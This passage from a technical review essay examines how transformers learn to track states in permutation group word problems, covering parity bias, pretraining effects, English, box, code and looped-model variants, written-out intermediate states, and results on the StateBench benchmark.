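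If every representation is equally strong in the inputs, the score of parity on S3 for a sequence of k elements is 2^((k−1)/2) times that of the 2 × 2 representation. This is a factor of 1.4 for two elements, 4 for five, and about 8 × 10¹⁴ for a hundred. Parity also needs fewer hidden units. For sequences of five elements, the networks that Marchetti and colleagues constructed need 192 units for parity and 12,288 for the rest of the permutation.

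Marchetti and colleagues tested the prediction on D3, the symmetry group of a triangle, which is the same group as S3. For sequences of two to five elements, the networks learned parity before the 2 × 2 representation, and the gap between the two grew with length. The theory predicts this growth, but they also changed the initial weights between lengths and used a different learning rate for two elements, so length may not be the only cause.

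The networks in this theory are very different from a twelve-layer transformer. The theory assumes polynomial activation functions, squared error and a particular way of encoding the inputs. The number of hidden units such a network needs also grows exponentially with sequence length, so it could not compose a hundred permutations. Marchetti and colleagues show that deeper networks can multiply in a tree, but they do not prove that training finds such solutions, and they leave open what training does in transformers. A scan also multiplies only two blocks at each node, and for two elements the theory gives parity an advantage of just 1.4. If the formula applied to transformers, the bias towards parity would be strong in a model learning to combine many actions at once and weak in one learning to build up products in pairs.

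### Equal scores, unequal learning

Zhang and Li tested whether the score could explain what transformers learn. They needed two parts of a group with the same score, and found them in S3 × C3. Each member of this group pairs a permutation from S3 with a number that is 0, 1 or 2. The permutations multiply as usual, and the numbers add modulo 3. For the numbers, C is 2 and n is 1. For the 2 × 2 representation of S3, C is 1 and n is 2, so the product C n is 2 in both cases. Zhang and Li fixed the input vectors so that A was the same as well, which makes the two scores equal at every sequence length.

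Three four-layer transformers, trained in the usual way on sequences of 100 pairs, learned the two parts of each pair unequally. From position 17 to position 100, they got the number right 98.6 to 99.9 per cent of the time and the parity of the permutation right at least 99.6 per cent of the time. But when they had the parity right, they got the permutation itself right only a third of the time, which is no better than guessing. They accurately composed only the first two or three permutations.

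In the notation of rotations and parities, the part these models failed to learn is also a sum modulo 3, except that each rotation takes its sign from the running parity. The models could add modulo 3 and compute the running parity, but they did not learn to combine the two. This suggests that order is the obstacle, though Zhang and Li note that the experiment does not isolate it as the cause. The result does not contradict the theorem, because the theorem concerns a different kind of network and assumes that no two scores are equal.

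However, the input vectors matter in transformers. In 17 runs on D4, Zhang and Li fixed these vectors and varied the strength of the one component that depends on order. When they strengthened it, the average number of actions that the models could compose exactly rose from 4.3 to between 9.0 and 9.5, but accuracy on the quotient class fell from 84 per cent to between 37 and 41 per cent. Weakening the component let the models learn the order-free part about 10,000 updates sooner. The two kinds of information seem to compete during training, and the encoding can affect which one the model learns better.

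The theory allows even the networks that the theorem covers to learn another representation before parity. On S3, if the 2 × 2 representation is more than √2 times as strong as parity in the inputs, it scores higher than parity at every sequence length, so the network should learn it first.

Parity can still be hard for transformers to learn because it is so sensitive to single changes. *PermuFormer* (2026) describes a transformer trained on several tasks about individual permutations. A linear probe could read a permutation's length (the number of pairs that are out of order) as soon as the model had processed the prompt. Parity is whether that length is odd or even, but a probe could read it only once the model had started generating further tokens. Parity may be easier to learn in the composition task, where the model can learn the parity of each action along with its token and gets feedback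 after every action.

### The puzzle of topic-model pretraining

None of this explains why pretraining on topic-model documents leads to the plain associative scan. One might expect it to lead to the parity-associative scan instead. Once a document's mix of topics is fixed, its words are drawn independently, so their order carries no information and the best prediction of the next word depends only on how often each word has appeared so far. This pretraining rewards counting words without regard to order, and a model can compute parity by the same kind of counting.

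The balance of odd and even permutations does not seem to determine which mechanism a model learns. Odd permutations make up 96, 66, 96 and more than 99 per cent of the tokens in the first set of topics, and 7, 75, 48 and 34 per cent in the second. The models learned the plain scan in both cases.

The models may learn a kind of counting that is too rough for computing parity. To recognize a topic, a model needs only approximate proportions of words, which hardly change when one more word appears. A model that has learned to ignore such small differences may be worse at distinguishing 50 odd permutations from 51.

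The input vectors could also affect which mechanism a model learns. Models often give similar vectors to words that appear in the same contexts. In the second set of topics, the even permutation 123 shares two topics with the odd permutation 213, and the even 312 shares another with the odd 321. If pretraining makes the vectors in these pairs more alike, it weakens the distinction between odd and even, and the experiments on D4 suggest that this could delay parity and help the order-dependent part. The first set fits this explanation less well, because it pairs 213 with the even 123 in one topic but with the odd 321 in another.

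The two explanations could be tested by training models on new documents in which some topics contain only the three even permutations and others only the three odd ones. If similar vectors are responsible, these documents should make parity easier to learn and push models towards the parity-associative scan. If rough counting is responsible, the models should still learn the plain scan.

Neither explanation accounts for the effect of ordinary text. Topic-model documents influence which mechanism both Pythia and GPT-2 learn. Real documents also have topics, but pretraining on them is associated with the plain scan in Pythia and makes no clear difference in GPT-2. Text may instead help Pythia learn the plain scan by giving it attention heads that look back a fixed distance. An experiment could test this by copying only those heads into a model with otherwise random weights and counting how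 often it learns the plain scan.

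## Whether the same mechanisms appear in natural language, code and written-out reasoning

In ordinary text, a rearrangement takes several words to describe, and the writer rarely states the full result after each rearrangement. The models in the main experiments had an easier task because every action was a single token and training supplied the correct state at every position.

### The shell game in English

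Li and colleagues wrote the S3 task in sentences, which made it closer to ordinary text. Starting from ABC, "Swap positions 2 and 3" gives ACB, "Rotate the last item to the front" gives BAC, and "Swap positions 1 and 2" restores ABC. They trained Pythia-160M models, with either pretrained or random initial weights, to give the final state at the last full stop.

In both the pretrained model and the one trained from scratch, the accuracy of the state probe rose exponentially with depth, and the patching boundary moved in growing steps. The pretrained model looked parity-associative, because a probe could read the parity well before the state and the patching map had the partly restored middle region. This model also computed the state unusually early in the network, perhaps because it could already understand the sentences. In the model trained from scratch, parity and state became readable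 at about the same rate. That suggests an associative method, though Li and colleagues are unsure whether it is strictly the plain scan.

On single-token actions, pretrained Pythia models show the opposite tendency and mostly learn the plain scan. The reversal may be chance, since Li and colleagues show one model of each kind, and the order of the training data alone can change the mechanism. But the English wording also makes parity easier to find. With three cups, every odd permutation is a swap, and every even one except the identity is a rotation. A model can therefore find the parity by counting the word "Swap", which a pretrained model already knows. In the single-token version, it has to learn which three tokens represent odd permutations.

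The wording also makes the patching results harder to interpret. A swap takes five tokens and a rotation seven, so a patch that ends at a fixed token can cover different numbers of actions in the two runs. If neither run starts with the identity, this happens only when the two first actions differ in parity, and those are the pairs that distinguish the two mechanisms. This misalignment can't fully explain the middle region, because Li and colleagues report that region only for the pretrained model.

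The parity probe needs no alignment, but sentence length could affect it too. A text of n actions with s swaps has 7n − 2s tokens, so for a fixed n, the number of swaps can be calculated from the text's length. Rewriting the instructions so that they all have the same length and the odd ones share no word would remove both problems.

### Objects in boxes

Li and colleagues still trained their models on the task. In *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) examined three pretrained models without further training: Gemma-2-2B, CodeLlama-13B and Llama-3.1-70B. Each text lists the contents of seven boxes, describes changes such as "Put the watch into Box 1" or "Remove the jar from Box 2", and ends with an unfinished sentence such as "Box 1 contains the".

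They trained linear probes on the vector at that last "the". In CodeLlama, probes that predicted the location of every object mentioned in the text were less than 30 per cent accurate, with chance at about 12 per cent. Probes that predicted only whether an object was in the queried box were nearly 90 per cent accurate, with chance at 50 per cent. The final vector therefore holds much more information about the queried box than about the whole arrangement.

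Tang and colleagues also looked for the box's earlier contents. If the models applied the changes one at a time across their layers, the earlier contents should have become readable in earlier layers than the final contents. Instead, both were most readable in about the same layers, and the earlier contents could be read less accurately. Tang and colleagues conclude that the models gather the relevant information in parallel once the question is clear.

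Patching individual attention heads shows how CodeLlama finds an object that someone has put in a box. Early in the network, heads at the box number in the "Put" sentence collect information about where the object appears in the text. Heads at the box number in the question retrieve this information, and others pass it to the last token. Later heads use the information to attend to the object and raise its score. The model uses a similar lookup for objects in the opening list, although many of the early heads are different.

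The model handles removal differently, by marking the removed object's own token with a signal that lowers its rank among the possible answers. When Tang and colleagues erased this signal at the word "jar" in an early layer, the model went back to predicting the jar. Erasing the corresponding information at the box number did not have this effect. The signal the model uses therefore seems to encode that the jar is gone, but not which box it was removed from.

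Tang and colleagues therefore predicted three kinds of mistake and tested each with 300 texts. The table shows how often the models wrongly left out the object.

| Situation | CodeLlama-13B | Llama-3.1-70B |
|---|---|---|
| The text removes an object from a box that does not contain it | 84% | 49% |
| Two boxes contain the same object, and the text removes it from one | 56% | 27% |
| The text removes an object, then puts it in another box | 62% | 1% |

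Erasing the signal at the best layer corrected 66, 73 and 24 per cent of CodeLlama's mistakes in the three situations. The low figure for the third makes sense because the model also has to work out which instruction came later. The larger model almost always did this correctly, so it can't rely only on a permanent "gone" mark.

These results do not rule out a scan, because the box task does not require one. Every instruction names the object it affects, and in a valid text each object stays where the last instruction about it put it. A model can therefore find the last mention of each object and ignore everything before it. By contrast, "Swap positions 2 and 3" names no cup, and its effect on cup A depends on all the earlier moves. Tang and colleagues likewise suspect that their results differ from those of Li and colleagues because the instructions name the objects.

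The search for earlier contents counts against applying the changes one by one, but not against a scan. A scan multiplies blocks of changes, so it would not leave a series of earlier states at the last position either. A closer test would use instructions such as "Swap the contents of Box 1 and Box 2" and trace the first instruction with prefix patching.

The models were also unreliable on the task. With no worked examples in the prompt, as in most of the internal analysis, CodeLlama gave the exact contents of non-empty boxes 12.6 per cent of the time after one relevant change. Llama-3.1-70B scored 28.8 per cent with empty boxes included. Two worked examples raised its score to 91.3 per cent after one change and 57.3 per cent after seven. For several experiments, Tang and colleagues kept only cases where the model got the answer, or at least its first word, right.

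### Swapping variables in Python

Code is closer to the permutation task, because a line such as `a, b = b, a` swaps two values without specifying them. In *Learning State-Tracking from Code Using Linear RNNs*, Siems, Grazzi and colleagues (2026) turned the S5 task into records of Python sessions, in which commands rearrange five variables and occasional print statements show part of the state. They trained models to predict the next token in these records, as in ordinary language-model training.

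They first fine-tuned Qwen3-0.6B, a pretrained transformer, on sessions of 64 commands. When each command swapped only two variables, accuracy fell quickly as the print statements became less frequent, from one per command to one every four commands. When commands could apply any permutation, the model did not learn the task.

They then trained models of 280 million parameters from scratch on 15,000 sessions of 8 to 64 commands, with a print statement after every one, two, four or eight commands. The transformer failed again. DeltaNet, a recurrent network that updates a stored matrix by a linear rule, learned the task in all five runs and stayed accurate on longer sessions, provided its updates could include reflections. A reflection can exchange two stored values, as a swap requires.

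The transformer results measure only accuracy. Siems and colleagues examined the internals of the DeltaNet, a recurrent network. Preventing one particular head from making reflections sharply reduced accuracy, while doing the same to any other head had no effect. This locates the DeltaNet's state tracking in that head, but doesn't show how the transformers processed the sessions they could handle.

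Sparse print statements could prevent a scan from forming even in a transformer deep enough to run one. If the first print statement comes after four arbitrary permutations, the shortest sequence the model must solve is already one of 207 million possibilities, so it has no shorter ones to start from. Siems and colleagues also used far fewer sequences than Li and colleagues, so the failure on 15,000 sessions does not show that transformers cannot learn from code.

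Real programs can also change state in ways that depend on hidden information. If a program swaps two variables only when a hidden coin toss comes up heads, the state is equally likely to be odd or even afterwards, so keeping a running parity doesn't help until something reveals the outcome. A scan could still work in principle by storing a table of probabilities for each block, because multiplying such tables is associative. Siems and colleagues analyse this kind of uncertainty for recurrent networks, but not for transformers.

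### Following one permutation for several hops

Looped transformers, which run the same layers several times, make intermediate steps easier to see. In the 16-node task of Sesodia and colleagues, the models received the permutation as a shuffled list of connections and had to follow it for up to 15 hops. Training never included the intermediate nodes.

At the main learning rate, a model that ran four layers eight times solved the task in all five runs, while an ordinary 32-layer model solved it in none. At a lower rate, the first model again solved it in all five runs and the ordinary model in four. The ordinary model can therefore represent a solution, but whether training finds it depends more on the learning rate.

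How quickly a looped model reaches the intermediate nodes depends on how many rounds it makes through its layers. Sesodia and colleagues probed three runs of models with 16 rounds on eight-hop questions, and in two of them the model took about one hop per round. Models with only four rounds made several hops per round.

This looks like the sequential method that Li and colleagues did not find in their permutation models. Doubling would also work here. The model could apply the permutation twice to get a two-hop map, apply that map twice to get a four-hop map, and so on, reaching eight hops in three doublings. But on a cycle of 16 nodes, no destination is more than eight hops away in one direction or the other, and 32 layers are more than enough to take those hops one at a time. In the third 16-round run, probes never found hops 2 to 7, although the model had the answer by round 10. The model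 may have skipped the intermediate nodes or stored them in a form that a linear probe cannot read.

In Sesodia and colleagues' patching test, the donor question had the same permutation but a different starting node. They copied the donor's vectors into the positions just before the answer and at its first digit, then ran the remaining rounds. In two of three runs, copying after the second round or later always produced the donor's answer. In the third run, this happened only from the sixth round on.

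A stricter test used a donor with a different permutation. If the copied vectors held only the current node, the model should have continued from that node along its own permutation. Only one of five runs gave the expected answer. The first test shows that the copied vectors determine the answer, but they probably contain more than the current node.

The hop task applies one fixed permutation repeatedly, whereas the word problem multiplies by a new one at every position. Sesodia and colleagues cite a closer comparison, *When Does Recurrence Become an Algorithm?* (2026), in which Tong Zhang, Junhao Hu and colleagues trained looped transformers on group word problems. According to Sesodia and colleagues' summary, those models solved a fixed number of further positions in each round. A scan would instead double the number of solved positions each round. Sharing weights between layers may therefore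 favour a different algorithm from the one ordinary transformers learn.

### Writing the states down

A model that writes out each state before moving on to the next needs no scan at all. It can use the rule

s_t = s_(t−1) a_t

and perform one multiplication for each state it writes. The written state becomes part of the input for the next step, so a hundred actions require a hundred runs of the network, one after another, but no single run has to combine more than two permutations. The depth required no longer grows with the length of the sequence.

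Zhang, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Finite State Automata Inside Transformers with Chain-of-Thought*, trained transformers to write out intermediate states before answering, a form of chain of thought. Even a single-layer model learned the products of A5 at every length they tested, up to 100 actions, when it wrote out the states. Without writing them out, a single-layer model failed on long sequences.

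To find the mechanism, they analysed a twelve-layer GPT-2 trained on the same task. They replaced the output of one component at a time with its output on a different problem and measured the change in the next written state. The largest effects came from the first feed-forward network at the position of the current action, which encodes that action, and from the last few feed-forward networks at the position where the model is about to write. The final feed-forward network alone supplied an average of 72 per cent of the increase in the correct state's score. Individual attention heads had much smaller effects, though attention still has to bring the current action to the writing position, and several heads may do this together.

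A5 has 3,600 combinations of previous state and current action, and 60 of them lead to each new state. Many hidden units in the late layers respond mainly to the 60 combinations that lead to one state. Zhang and colleagues could assign 90 per cent of the units in the last layer to a state this way, and 15.5 per cent matched their set of combinations perfectly. Prompts activated nearly the same units when they led to the same state, and nearly separate units when they led to different states. On a combined scale where 1 is perfect, the model scored 0.991.

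The one-step rule was tested by putting errors into the written states. Errors before the latest state hardly affected the next answer, but an error in the latest state reduced accuracy to 0.017, about the chance rate of one in 60. The model therefore relies on the latest written state rather than recomputing the product from the original actions. Counting how often the wrong answer equals the false state multiplied by the next action would be even more informative.

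Two changes to the training texts bring back some computation that the model does not write down. Training on texts that contain false states raised accuracy after a false state from 0.017 to 0.896. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the model uses the vector from which it predicted the previous state, since that vector still encodes the correct state. When they trained another model on texts with states randomly left out, probes could read the states one and two steps beyond the next one. That model had evidently learned to combine two or three actions in a single run. A short scan is one way to do this, but the probes do not show which method the model used.

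A model that writes out each state can still fail on sequences longer than those it was trained on. One trained on up to 20 actions got 99 per cent of sequences right at length 20, 53 per cent at 23 and none at 30, while an LSTM got them all right. The multiplication is the same at every step, so the model may be failing to find the right action in a longer input. Tang and colleagues offer another reason why written steps help in the box task. Some of the information linking objects to boxes weakens as the list of changes grows, and writing out the steps breaks the problem into shorter stretches.

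### Current models on StateBench

*A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (November 2026) introduced StateBench, which tests whether models can report the final values of up to 16 main variables after 8 to 64,000 assignments. The benchmark has four levels of difficulty.

| Level | Typical assignment | What the model has to find |
|---|---|---|
| R-trivial | give a variable a value that never changes | that value |
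| Aperiodic | overwrite a variable with a new value | the last value written |
| Soluble | add a number to a variable, modulo a fixed number | the sum since the last overwrite |
| General finite | swap two variables | where each value has moved |

The box task resembles the aperiodic level, because the latest instruction about an object determines where it is. S5 belongs to the general level. S3 is a solvable group, but the soluble level has no counterpart to its order-dependent swaps and rotations, because the additions to each variable between overwrites can be made in any order.

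The researchers tested Olmo 3, an open transformer with 7 billion parameters, a hybrid version with recurrent layers, and some smaller models. They presented the same problems in six formats, including code, spreadsheet instructions and people moving between rooms, and scored each model on its best format. Both 7-billion-parameter models did well on the easiest level and got about 90 per cent right on the aperiodic level. On the general level, every model did no better than chance at every length.

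They also tested four commercial models released in September 2026: Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. The models did well on the two easier levels. On the soluble and general levels, they handled shorter problems but fell to chance somewhere between 10,000 and 64,000 tokens, or roughly 400 to 4,000 assignments at the benchmark's typical 15 to 25 tokens per assignment.

These scores measure accuracy and are not direct evidence of mechanism. The commercial models had to produce the final values themselves, and a correct answer could come from a scan inside the network, written intermediate states or a mixture of the two. Failure at 64,000 tokens also does not rule out a scan on shorter problems, since a scan of fixed depth can only handle sequences up to a maximum length.

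The researchers also trained 275-million-parameter transformers directly on StateBench problems. The models did not fully learn the general level even at the training lengths of 8 to 256 assignments, although Li and colleagues' smaller models learned to compose a hundred permutations from S5. The training signal may explain much of the difference, because a StateBench text gives the values only at the end.

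Problems on the general level also mix swaps with overwrites. An overwrite destroys the old value and has no inverse, so it is not a permutation and has no parity. A plain scan could still combine such assignments in blocks, but a model could not rely on the parity of the whole sequence, because that parity would be undefined.
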